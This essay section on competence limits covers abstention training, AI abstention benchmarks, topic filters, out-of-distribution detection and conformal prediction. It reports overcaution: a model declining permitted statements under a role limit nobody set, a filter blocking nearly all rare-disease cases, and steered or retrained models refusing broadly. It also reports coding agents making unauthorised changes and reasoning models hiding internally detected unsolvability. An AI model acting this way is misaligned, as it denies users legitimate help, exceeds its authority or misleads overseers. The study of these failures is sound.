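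People judge their own competence better one question at a time than overall. Eva and Regehr (2011), in *Exploring the divergence between self-assessment and self-monitoring*, found the usual weak link between people's overall ratings of themselves and their performance. But people's decisions to answer or defer particular questions were strongly related to whether they knew the answer. This is more encouraging for the duty to say "this is outside my field", which applies to particular questions, though it doesn't help much when a question seems familiar but isn't.

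*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes when an expert's intuition can be trusted. Kahneman was known for documenting errors of judgment, and Klein for studying firefighters and others who make good decisions quickly, but they agreed on two conditions. The work must contain regular cues that predict what will happen, and the expert must have had enough practice and feedback to learn them. Feeling confident doesn't show that either condition holds. An auditor may be good at checking accounts and bad at spotting fraud without noticing where the skill stops. Kahneman and Klein thought engineers and weather forecasters were more willing than most to turn down questions outside their competence, because their work gives them clear feedback and their mistakes have consequences.

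Forensic pathology gives much less feedback, since a pathologist who names the wrong cause of death may never find out. The problem probably gets worse the further experts go from their own field. As Ballantyne and Dunning point out in *Trespassing Onto Other Experts' Turf*, skills are less likely to carry over to more distant fields, where the expert will also have had the least feedback.

### Answering only above a threshold

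In machine learning, the equivalent of the duty is selective prediction. The system attaches a confidence score to each answer, and the deployer sets a threshold *t*. The system answers if the score is at least *t* and otherwise declines. Two quantities describe the result:

- coverage = cases answered ÷ all cases
- error among answered cases = wrong answers given ÷ cases answered.

Suppose the hospital's blood-pressure assistant receives ten questions. Its confidence in each answer, from highest to lowest, and whether the answer is right, are:

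| Case | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence (%) | 98 | 96 | 93 | 90 | 86 | 81 | 74 | 66 | 58 | 45 |
| Answer | right | wrong | right | right | right | right | wrong | right | wrong | wrong |

The deployer can now try different thresholds:

| Threshold | Coverage | Wrong answers given | Error among answered | Right answers withheld |
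|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 4 | 40% | 0 |
| 60% | 80% | 2 | 25% | 0 |
| 80% | 60% | 1 | 17% | 1 |
| 95% | 20% | 1 | 50% | 5 |

Plotting error against coverage gives the error-coverage curve. A 60% threshold is clearly better than none, because it removes two wrong answers and no right ones. Raising it to 80% removes one more wrong answer and one right one. Raising it further removes only right answers, because the one remaining mistake is case 2, where the assistant is 96% confident. If case 2 is the transplant patient, no sensible threshold will catch that mistake.

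The curve depends only on the order of the scores. If an assistant halved all its confidence scores, the curve would stay the same, and the deployer would only need to halve the threshold. But a deployer who wants to read "90%" as "right nine times in ten" needs calibrated scores, which match the actual success rates.

Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Know2Guess*, measured both coverage and calibration in nine models that anyone can download. The test had 867 answerable questions and 213 without a supported answer, such as who painted a mural that the researchers had made up. Four of the models show the range:

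| Model | Coverage | Error among answered | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 98% | 66% | 11% | 0.1% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 79% | 55% | 94% | 4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 77% | 50% | 92% | 6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51% | 46% | 100% | 36% |

Qwen3-8B had a perfect score on the unanswerable questions alone. Compared with Qwen3.5-9B, it gave 157 fewer wrong answers but also 122 fewer right ones. This is a net benefit if a wrong answer does at least as much harm as a right answer does good.

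The models' stated confidence was badly calibrated. For Qwen3.5-9B, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 48 percentage points. Since only half of its answers were right, its stated confidence must have been near 100% most of the time.

How often models declined also depended heavily on the instructions. With a more compact prompt, Llama-3-8B declined 73% of the unanswerable questions instead of 11%, while its accuracy on the answerable ones fell from 41% to 37%. Some models may also have recognised the style of the invented questions. Given one answerable and one unanswerable question, a simple classifier using only word and letter patterns could pick out the unanswerable one about 98% of the time.

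### How training rewards a guess

A student who loses nothing for a wrong answer has no reason to leave a blank. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that developers train and grade language models under the same incentive. Suppose a right answer scores 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. A guess with probability *p* of being right scores *p* on average, which is never worse than declining.

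If a wrong answer instead loses *k* points, a guess with probability *p* of being right scores *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive only when *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). A penalty of 1 makes guessing worthwhile above 50% confidence, and a penalty of 9 above 90%. Kalai and colleagues want the most popular benchmarks to change their scoring, because another test for invented answers would do little while the leaderboards still reward guessing.

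Human preferences tend to have the same effect. Developers often train models on human ratings of the models' answers, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one.

Newer training methods pay models to abstain. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, with these rewards (leaving out a point for correct formatting):

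| Response | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | – |
| Wrong or invented answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know", without identifying what is missing | −1 | 0.3 |
| "I don't know", and correctly identifying what is missing | – | 1 |

The model went from declining 9.4% of unanswerable questions to declining 68.1%, while the much larger DeepSeek-R1 declined 52.2%. False refusals rose only from 18.8% to 20.4%, but without the penalty for needless refusals, the model wrongly declined 36.2% of answerable questions. The gains were smaller on tests from other sources. On Abstain-QA, for example, the model went from declining 30% of unanswerable questions to declining 40%.

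These rewards teach a model to report missing data but discourage it from reporting that it lacks competence. If a question has an answer that the model can't work out, the model loses a point for saying "I don't know" but nothing for a wrong guess. A pharmacist could answer the transplant patient's question, so a model trained this way would score better by guessing.

*Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (An and Xu, 2025) comes closer to rewarding an admission of incompetence. During training, the model answers each question ten times and labels each answer "sure" or "unsure". Software groups answers that mean the same thing. The model earns a reward for "sure" if at least five answers agree with the one it labelled, and for "unsure" if fewer do. Since a model can repeat the same mistake ten times, An and Xu add a separate reward for correct answers.

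An and Xu's comparison of their method with an older one, R-Tuning, shows that caution learned on one dataset can transfer poorly to other questions. R-Tuning teaches a model to abstain on questions like those it previously got wrong. On a measure of how well Qwen2.5-7B balanced answering and abstaining, R-Tuning scored 83 out of 100 on the dataset used for training, against 77 for An and Xu's method. On unfamiliar trivia questions, it scored 54 against 81. The R-Tuning model had become cautious about almost everything outside its training data, and it answered only 15% of the trivia questions correctly, compared with 52% for the original model.

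### What models admit when tested

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim et al., 2025) tested 20 models, including GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and several versions of Llama 3, on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. One asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Results ranged from nearly zero on MediQ, a set of medical cases with details missing, to nearly perfect on questions whose answers nobody knows.

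Extra training in reasoning made models worse at abstaining. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B and s1.1, two models trained to reason step by step, abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. They sometimes expressed uncertainty while reasoning and then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models registered internally whether a problem was solvable but did not report this in their answers. The exact figures matter less than the pattern, because all of these models are now old and a smaller model graded the AbstentionBench answers with about 88% accuracy.

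*PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) ran something close to the invented-terms experiment on 23 models. It used more than 60,000 plausible names for things that don't exist, such as "hemophilia lymphoma", made by recombining parts of real names. When asked whether such a term existed, Gemini 3.6 Flash wrongly treated it as real 6% of the time. When asked what the term meant, it supplied a meaning 42% of the time. For Gemma 3 12B the figures were 33% and 87%. The rate for the second question is the better guide to ordinary use, because a patient who asks about dosage doesn't first ask whether the question makes sense.

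Specialist training had mixed effects. These are the average rates at which models gave information about invented terms from their own specialty:

| Specialist model | Specialist's rate | General model it was compared with |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B (medicine) | 47% | 90% |
| BioMistral 7B (medicine) | 76% | 67% |
| SaulLM 7B (law) | 90% | 64% |

SaulLM and BioMistral resemble the people who felt like experts in finance, though the cause may be quite different. A deployer shouldn't assume that a medical model is better at recognising the limits of medical knowledge.

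Jung and Gonen also checked 64 responses in which a model abstained, and 11 of them went on to make a false claim about something related. One response included a disclaimer about having no information on a "Delta Air train crash" and then described an incident that hadn't happened. This is the pattern Satta describes, a disclaimer followed by an opinion, and a benchmark that counts only the disclaimer will mark it as a success. Web search often helps with invented terms, because it finds nothing, but it helps less with rare real terms, because it finds a few results that the model may still misread.

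Most of these questions have no answer at all, so they can't test whether a model can identify which answerable questions are beyond it. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly. The researchers had Qwen3 and OLMo2 models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, choose whether to solve or delegate each problem before attempting it. They measured each model's actual ability by having it try every problem five times, then used reinforcement learning to reward choices that matched the results. In Kahneman and Klein's terms, this gave the model practice with clear feedback.

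It worked fairly well. On mathematics, Qwen3-4B's score for choosing correctly rose from 0.51 to 0.80, where 1 is perfect, and it solved as many problems as before. The choices also reflected the model's own ability, not just how hard a problem was in general. On coding problems, they tracked a model's own success rate even after the researchers allowed for how well a different model did.

The skill carried over only partly to other subjects. Before this training, Qwen3-1.7B attempted all 722 coding problems and solved 56% on a single try. After training on mathematics alone, it still attempted 83%, with a success rate of 58%. Qwen3-4B scored 0.64 on science when trained on science but only 0.51 when trained on mathematics. Self-assessment is also specific to each model. When the researchers used Qwen3-8B's choices for the smaller 1.7B model, it attempted too many problems. A deployer that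 replaces its model should therefore test self-assessment again.

Another way to make a model more cautious is steering, which changes the numbers inside the model while it runs. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, compared the internal activity that answerable and unanswerable questions produced, and added the difference to the model's activity as it wrote. The steered models abstained far more on subjective, ambiguous and out-of-date questions. But they also did so in small talk:

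| Model | Small talk, normal | Small talk, steered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 90% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 8% | 64% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8% | 86% |

The steered Llama replied to "what's up?" by saying that there was no prior conversation or context. The test used only 50 small-talk prompts, but the effect is far too large to be chance. Steering seems to have made the models withhold answers in general, without making them better at judging which answers to withhold.

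Most of these tests used small or older models, so they are weak evidence about the strongest current ones.

### How much weight a model's report can carry

A model's report about its own limits is informative. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites earlier evidence that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. The report's usefulness to a deployer depends on how often the model misses a real limit, how often it reports a limit it doesn't have, and how common difficult questions are.

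Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions are unanswerable, and an assistant behaves as Abstain-R1 did on its main test. It would decline about 34 of those 50, along with about 194 of the other 950. Only about 15% of the questions it declined would be unanswerable, though it would have answered some of the others incorrectly. About 16 of the 772 questions it answered would be unanswerable, or about 2%, compared with 5% if it answered everything. That reduction is useful, but a hospital couldn't rely on it alone for drug doses.

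Even this calculation assumes that the assistant's error rates stay the same on unfamiliar questions, and there is a mathematical reason to doubt that. Suppose a program adds up the features of a mole into a score *s* and reports its confidence that the mole is malignant as 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)). A typical malignant mole scores 2, which gives a confidence of 88%. If a strange image has the same features at three times the strength, it scores 6, which gives 99.8%, even if the program has never seen anything like it. The formula measures how far the image is from the boundary between the two categories, but not how far it is from the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2019), in *Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away From the Training Data*, proved that a common kind of neural network has this problem.

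Something similar can happen with language models, though they are more complicated. The transplant patient's question looks like thousands of ordinary questions about taking a tablet with food, so the ordinary answer will seem just as likely. Asking the model ten times may not help, because it may give the same answer each time. Its confidence would fall only if it had learned how the transplant changes the answer, and it hasn't. Ballantyne makes the same argument about people.

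When a model flags a question as outside its domain, the deployer can therefore treat that as a reason to stop and pass the case on, using one of the methods in the section on referral. The deployer shouldn't treat a confident answer as evidence that the question was within the verified domain, unless it has measured how often the model flags unfamiliar cases of the same kind. Without those measurements, it needs a detector that doesn't depend on the model's own answer.

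## Automatic checks for unfamiliar inputs

A deployer of AI can have a second program check every request before the model answers. Courts and hospitals have no such automatic check on their experts. Judges mostly rule on an opinion when a lawyer objects, and a proctor watches only a surgeon's first cases. The second program doesn't have to rely on the confidence the model states, which can stay high on a question unlike any in the model's training data.

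A scope filter checks whether a request is on a permitted topic. An out-of-distribution detector checks whether the input resembles the cases developers used to train or test the system. The hospital's blood-pressure assistant needs a filter to block questions about cholesterol tablets and a detector to flag the transplant patient.

### Filtering by topic

*Carolina Guide* (2026) describes a university's assistant for questions about academic policy. One component screens each question before the system looks anything up, and sends a fixed refusal if the question is prohibited. Another checks the draft answer. Strict filters like this often reject a valid question because it contains a word from a forbidden topic. When that happens, the system searches its permitted material and offers rephrased questions to click on.

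Deployers can train a small model to do the filtering. In *Fence*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) built one for a JPMorgan chatbot that answers questions about a cash-management product. They trained the filter on 250 real questions and 250 off-topic ones written by another model, then tested it on 200 real questions, 46 of them off-topic. The macro F1 score in the table averages how well a filter identifies on-topic and off-topic questions, and 1 is perfect.

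| Filter | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, trained for this chatbot | 76% | 0.66 |
| GPT-5.2 with written instructions | 72% | 0.45 |
| The same small model, untrained | 77% | 0.44 |

A filter that accepted every question would be right about the 154 on-topic ones, for an accuracy of 77% and a macro F1 of 0.44. The untrained model did no better than this baseline, and GPT-5.2 did hardly any better. GPT-5.2 might do better with instructions written by a careful person, since another model wrote the ones it used. The trained filter was clearly the best of the three, but it misjudged about a quarter of the questions.

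Filters can also be far too strict. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a set of rare-disease cases, and a block stopped nearly all of them before the model produced any text. Only six responses got through. Three other models refused none of the cases and ranked the right diagnosis first in 21% to 28% of them. According to Anthropic's documentation, an older model would handle blocked requests, but this never happened in these tests. The block came from the developer rather than a hospital's list of topics, but a rare-disease clinic would still have lost the answers.

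A model can even follow a limit that nobody set. In *ScopeBench* (2026), a test about cultural norms, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined about a fifth of one set of statements, typically after explaining its role. None of the other 20 models evaded more than 0.9%. A deployer who counts only refusals can't tell this behaviour from an admission of ignorance, and the two need different remedies.

### Reworded questions

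OffTopicEval, in which Lei and colleagues gave 20 open-weight (freely downloadable) models 21 single-purpose roles, also included a harder kind of off-topic question. Software reworded each question so that it looked like part of the assistant's job but still asked for the same information. The largest Qwen-3 model, with 235 billion parameters, had these results in English:

- it accepted 99.05% of the permitted questions
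- it refused 99.32% of the plain off-topic questions
- it refused 28.70% of the reworded ones.

The two refusal rates average 64.01%. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the acceptance rate *A* and the average refusal rate *R*, which is 2*AR*/(*A* + *R*). Here that is 2 × 99.05 × 64.01 / (99.05 + 64.01), or 77.77. A harmonic mean is low whenever either number is low, so a model that accepted everything would score 0, although the ordinary average of its two rates would be 50.

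Reworded questions make up half of the refusal rate, so the score is too harsh on an assistant whose users have no reason to disguise what they want. But people sometimes disguise a request by accident, for example by asking about a cholesterol tablet in the middle of a long question about blood pressure.

Answering one off-topic question can make a model more likely to answer others. In the role of a human-resources assistant, Llama-3.3 refused 99.6% of plain off-topic questions, but only 53.0% after it had answered a reworded off-topic question. Mistral's rate barely changed. A separate filter that reads each question without the earlier conversation avoids this problem, but it may misclassify a short follow-up such as "and for my son?"

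Lei and colleagues also tried adding a reminder after the user's question. One version told the model to go back to its original instructions, which state its scope. The other had the model reduce the question to its simplest form before responding. The overall scores were:

| Model | No reminder | Reminder of the scope | Question restated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B | 53.9 | 95.0 | 77.3 |
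| Qwen-3 30B | 65.1 | 91.9 | 83.2 |
| Phi-4 15B | 71.9 | 86.8 | 88.6 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 63.9 | 51.2 | 57.5 |
| GPT-5 | 89.0 | 91.9 | 92.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 79.9 | 71.4 | 83.6 |

A scope reminder takes almost no effort to add, and it nearly solved the problem for Llama. But it also cut Gemma's acceptance of permitted questions from 74% to 37%, and Flash-Lite's from 97% to 57%. A deployer has to test the reminder on permitted questions as well as forbidden ones.

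All the models in this test date from 2025 or earlier, and the best already did well without a reminder. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 97.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 97.1. Newer evidence comes mostly from agents. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tested three coding agents on 128 tasks each. With the users' original requests, 13 of Claude Code's tasks, 54 of Codex's and 24 of Qwen Code's ended with changes the user hadn't authorised. When the researchers added an explicit statement of scope, none did. In those reruns, the checking program wrongly blocked about 6%, 1% and 0% of the agents' actions, respectively.

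Zero failures in 128 tasks is still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 2.3% for each agent, by the same calculation as for Utah's clean cases. No agent attempted anything out of scope in the reruns, so the reruns don't measure how many such attempts the checking program would have missed.

An unrelated test, also called *ScopeBench* (2026), was much harder because its agents could reach their goal only by going outside the stated scope. Models with very similar capability differed significantly in how often they stayed within it, so a deployer can't assume that a more capable model will be better at staying within its limits.

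### Measuring distance from familiar cases

A topic filter can't detect whether a permitted input is unusual. *Hybrid ConvNeXtV2–ViT Architecture with Ontology-Driven Explainability and Out-of-Distribution Awareness* points out that a program that reads chest X-rays will eventually receive a picture of a leg. Unless something stops it, the program may report lung findings from that picture.

One common detector measures how far a new input is from the training data. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) introduced it for neural networks, using a measure called the Mahalanobis distance. The version in *Image-based Novel Fault Detection with Deep Learning Classifiers using Hierarchical Labels* (2024) works like this:

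1. Run the trained network on its training images and record each image's features, *g*(*x*), which are the numbers the network computes just before its final answer.
2. Average the features within each category *k* to find the category's centre, *μ*ₖ.
3. Compute the covariance matrix *Σ*, which describes how much each feature varies within a category and which features vary together.
4. For a new image *x*, compute its squared distance from each centre: *D*ₖ(*x*) = (*g*(*x*) − *μ*ₖ)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*g*(*x*) − *μ*ₖ).
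5. Take the smallest of these distances, and flag the image if it is greater than a threshold *c*.

Suppose a program classifies moles by two features, uneven colour and ragged edges. Malignant moles centre on (6, 6) and harmless ones on (2, 2). Within each category, both features have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.8, so moles with more uneven colour usually have more ragged edges. For an image that differs from a centre by *a* on the first feature and *b* on the second, the formula becomes (*a*² + *b*² − 1.6*ab*)/0.36.

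| New image | Difference from the malignant centre | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| (7.5, 7.5) | 1.5 and 1.5 | 2.5 |
| (7.5, 4.5) | 1.5 and −1.5 | 22.5 |

Both images are farther from the harmless centre than from the malignant one, so these are their smallest distances. On an ordinary graph, they would be equally far from the malignant centre. The second gets a much larger score because it combines very uneven colour with fairly smooth edges, a combination that was rare in the training images.

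To choose the threshold, the deployer scores a set of familiar images that nobody used in training and picks the value that 95% of them fall below. If that value is 6, the program answers for the first image and flags the second. It will also flag about 5% of familiar images. The deployer can estimate what share of unfamiliar images the detector catches only by testing it on unfamiliar examples. The examples the deployer thinks of may not resemble the images that arrive.

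Measuring distance corrects the fault in the earlier mole program, whose confidence rose to 99.8% when an image had the usual features at three times their usual strength, because such an image would be far from both centres. A refinement called *Mahalanobis++* (2025) gives up some of this protection by rescaling every image's features to the same overall length before measuring. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) explains the rescaling as a way to stop overall strength from affecting the score. It improves detection in *Mahalanobis++*'s tests, but it would also make an image with tripled features indistinguishable from an ordinary one.

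### Looking at a language model's internal activity

In *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, Shaheen and Mendelson (2026) trained a detector for language models using only permitted texts. This helps because nobody can collect examples of every out-of-scope question a user might ask.

A language model processes text through a series of layers. Shaheen and Mendelson used a sparse autoencoder to break the activity in each layer into about 16,000 features, many of which have readable labels such as "terms related to acquisitions and financial transactions". They kept the ten most active features in each layer and counted how often, in permitted texts, each feature in one layer was followed by each feature in the next. A new text gets a high score if its sequence of features is improbable for a permitted text.

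They tested the method on two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and compared it with an existing method, which measures how much extra training on permitted texts raises the probability the model assigns to a text. The table shows the share of permitted texts that each method wrongly flagged when set to catch 95% of the texts that weren't permitted. The first figure in each pair is for the 2-billion-parameter model and the second is for the 9-billion-parameter model.

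| Permitted texts | Texts to catch | Internal activity | Existing method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Short film reviews | 11% / 7% | 0.3% / 0.4% |
| Newsgroup posts | Longer film reviews | 62% / 34% | 0.7% / 1.7% |
| One of four news topics | The other three topics | 3–51% / 31–59% | 67–80% / 70–79% |
| 150 kinds of request to an assistant | Other requests | 83% / 48% | 56% / 64% |

The new method was worse at the easy task of separating very different kinds of text, but better at the harder task of separating news topics. Neither method was usable on the 150 kinds of request. Shaheen and Mendelson think the features are so coarse that requests with quite different purposes produce similar activity.

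Some of the detector's mistakes on news topics were borderline cases. When business was the permitted topic, most of the science and technology articles it failed to flag were about technology companies' finances, such as a rise in Intel's profits, and a person might well have called them business news. A hospital will face the same difficulty with a question about whether a blood-pressure tablet is safe to take with a cholesterol tablet, and has to decide in advance whether that question is within the permitted topic.

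Gemma 2 is an old, small model, and the method may work better on larger ones. But it requires access to a model's internal activity, which a hospital usually doesn't have if it rents the model from another company.

### Conformal prediction and its assumption

None of these detectors controls how often the system's answers are right. Conformal prediction does, under certain conditions. It gives a set of possible answers instead of one, and the deployer chooses how often the set should contain the right answer, for example 90% of the time. *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing* (2024) describes the procedure, which has three steps:

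1. Take *n* past cases with known answers that nobody used in training, and score how badly the program did on each. A common score is 1 minus the probability that the program gave to the right answer.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest, and take the one in position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up, as the cut-off. Here *α* is the error rate the deployer will tolerate.
3. For a new case, keep every answer whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

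With 99 past cases and an *α* of 0.1, the cut-off is the 90th score. If that score is 0.7, the mole program keeps every diagnosis to which it gives a probability of at least 30%. It keeps one diagnosis for a mole it rates 88% likely to be malignant, but both for a mole it rates 60% likely, and the deployer can send that second patient to a dermatologist.

The guarantee holds because, if the new case is the same sort of case as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore falls within the first 90 places 90% of the time. The program doesn't have to be accurate, because a poor program just produces larger sets. But the cases have to be exchangeable, which means that any order of the 100 was equally likely. If a transplant clinic opened after the hospital collected its 99 cases, the clinic's patients aren't exchangeable with those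 cases.

The guarantee is also only an average, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) makes clear. Suppose 5% of patients have had a transplant. If the sets contain the right answer for 94% of the other patients and only 14% of the transplant patients, the overall rate is still 90%. (Statisticians call this rate coverage, but it has nothing to do with the share of cases a system decides itself. "Hit rate" avoids the confusion.)

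*When Does Score Fusion Help?* uses the same ranking to set a detector's threshold. The detector flags a new input if its distance is greater than that of nearly all familiar inputs. This limits false alarms on familiar inputs, but it doesn't guarantee that the detector will catch any particular share of unfamiliar ones.

The hit rate can fall sharply when cases stop being exchangeable. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, Eniolade (2026) trained five programs to recognise chronic kidney disease from the records of 400 patients at a hospital in India. The target hit rate was 90%. The programs reached 80% to 98% on other patients from the same hospital, but only 21% to 25% on 97 patients in Boston.

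The sets didn't grow to reflect the uncertainty. One program gave every Boston patient a set containing just one diagnosis, which was right for 23.7% of them. Exactly that share had kidney disease, so the program had apparently diagnosed it in everyone. A deployer who released an answer whenever it was the only one in its set would have released all of these diagnoses.

Eniolade intended this as a stress test. It was severe because seven of the 24 measurements were missing for every Boston patient, and the programs substituted typical values from India. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) reports on a more ordinary change, using intensive-care records from 82 hospitals. The researchers set the cut-off at some hospitals and tested it at others, comparing patients with and without a particular measurement on record.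 In the worse-served group, the hit rate missed its target by only about 3 or 4 percentage points on average.

Giving each group its own cut-off reduced that error. But when You and colleagues looked at each hospital separately, the improvement was smaller for all three of their prediction programs, and for one the error increased. Combining hospitals can hide errors. If the target is a 90% hit rate, for example, a hospital at 80% and one at 100% average out to exactly the target. A hospital that buys a system with a conformal guarantee should therefore ask for the hit rate at hospitals like its own.

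A change in how common each disease is can break the guarantee even if every image looks familiar, as *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) showed by resampling a test set. It suggests collecting new cases with known answers at each site and resetting the cut-off. If conditions keep changing, the program can adjust the cut-off as outcomes arrive. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) tried this on data from the COVID-19 pandemic, when hit rates that had been near the 90% target came to range from 12% to 100%. The adjustment restored the average hit rate but made the sets much less informative.

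### Why most alarms are false

Out-of-domain requests are often rare, and that makes even a good detector's alarms unreliable. Suppose 1% of 10,000 requests are out of domain, and a detector catches 95% of those while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. It flags 95 of the 100 out-of-domain requests and 495 of the 9,900 ordinary ones. Only 95 of its 590 alarms, or 16%, are real. The same detector looks very different if the share of out-of-domain requests changes:

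| Out-of-domain requests | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 10 | about 500 | 2% |
| 1% | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 10% | 950 | 450 | 68% |

The detector is still useful in the 1% case, because it should have stopped only 5 of the 9,410 requests it lets through. Whether that is worth 495 false alarms depends largely on what happens to flagged requests, and the section on referral covers the cost of sending them to people. The false-alarm rate would have to fall below about 1% for half the alarms to be real. The lowest rate that Shaheen and Mendelson's own method achieved on any test was about 3%.

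The calculation also shows why a deployer shouldn't copy a threshold from a benchmark. Researchers often test detectors on sets where a large share of the inputs are out of domain, which makes most alarms look justified.

### On-topic questions with unusual facts

The transplant patient is still the hardest case. The question passes the scope filter, and if the patient doesn't mention the transplant, no detector can flag it, because nothing in the input distinguishes it from an ordinary question.

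The accuracy of hospital prediction programs can fall substantially when the patients change, even if the task stays the same. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, sells programs that estimate patients' risks. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined 22 independent studies covering more than 2.3 million patients. It used a measure called AUROC, which is the chance that a program gives a higher score to a patient who has the problem than to one who doesn't. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

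| Epic's program predicts | Epic's own figure | Independent studies |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |
| Death, to prompt end-of-life planning | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Unplanned return to hospital | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Sudden deterioration | 0.80 | 0.79 |

The deterioration program held up well on average, so performance doesn't always drop much at a new site. Here too, though, some results were much worse than the average. One study tested how well the program predicted unplanned returns to hospital among 467 patients who were receiving antibiotics by drip or injection outside hospital. Its score fell to 0.51, no better than a coin toss, even though these patients were on topic, since the program was meant to predict who would come back.

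Unfamiliar patients explain only part of the decline. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, say the first sepsis program may also have performed poorly because it used antibiotic orders to predict sepsis, and doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection. Epic's second version fixes some of these weaknesses and lets each hospital adjust it with its own records. It scored between 0.82 and 0.92 across four health systems and beat the first version at every one.

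Even after that adjustment, the same score meant different things at different hospitals. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan needed an alarm threshold of 14 out of 100, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have missed many more patients. Most of the alarms were false, as the base-rate calculation would predict, and only 13% to 26% were real.

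An input can look like the training data even after its meaning has changed. *Toward universal representations of the living* describes programs that appeared to detect pneumonia but partly relied on marks left by a particular brand of X-ray machine, and early-warning systems that learned from which tests doctors chose to order. If a hospital starts ordering a test for everyone, an order for that test no longer suggests that a doctor is worried. Each record still looks like the training data, so a detector that examines only the inputs cannot detect the change. The hospital can discover the change only by comparing predictions with what later happened to the patients.

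Missing facts are easier to handle because software can check for them directly. Epic recommends ignoring its second sepsis program's scores during a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, since early scores without one vary too much. The blood-pressure assistant's check for kidney disease and transplants would work the same way. But such a rule can leave out the people who most need an answer. At Michigan, 30% of the patients who developed sepsis met the criteria for it in that first hour, before the program had a blood count.

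## Referral, handover and safe stopping

When an expert or an AI system reaches the limit of its competence, the person who asked for help still needs it. Professions therefore have rules for passing work on. Rules for automated driving also cover what the vehicle should do if nobody can take over.

### Duties to pass work on

A doctor can consult a colleague, asking for advice but keeping the patient, or refer the patient, handing the relevant part of the care to the colleague. The UK's General Medical Council expects doctors to refer when this serves the patient's needs. A family doctor who hears an unusual heart murmur in a patient with asthma refers the patient to a cardiologist but usually continues to treat the asthma.

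The American Bar Association's model rules let a lawyer take a case in an unfamiliar field if they study the field first or bring in a lawyer who already knows it. In an emergency, a lawyer who can't reach a better-qualified colleague may give advice, but only as much as the emergency requires.

Large audit firms keep a central technical office for difficult questions, such as how a client should value an unusual financial contract. International auditing standards require the lead auditor to agree on a conclusion with the people consulted and make sure the team follows it, but the lead auditor remains responsible for the whole audit.

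An AI system can't use the first option as easily as a lawyer can. An assistant that looks up a transplant guideline before replying may well give a better answer, but its verified domain hasn't grown, because nobody has tested how well it applies guidelines it has just read.

### What makes a referral work

The first requirement for referral is that someone is available to take the case. A chatbot that tells a patient to see a doctor hasn't helped much if the next appointment is three months away.

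Referring a case also mustn't cost the expert too much. In most US states, a lawyer who refers a case can share the fee with the lawyer who takes it, if the client agrees and the lawyers meet certain other conditions. US law generally bars doctors from taking payment for referrals, because it could tempt them to refer patients who don't need to be referred. A hospital also sets incentives when it buys an AI system. If it pays the vendor for each request the system completes alone, the vendor loses that payment whenever the system defers.

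Finally, when a case is referred, its record needs to go with it. *Referral and Consultation Communication Between Primary Care and Specialist Physicians* (O'Malley and Reschovsky, 2011) reports a survey of American doctors. About 69% of primary care doctors said they always or mostly sent specialists the patient's history and the reason for the referral, but only 35% of specialists said they always or mostly received them.

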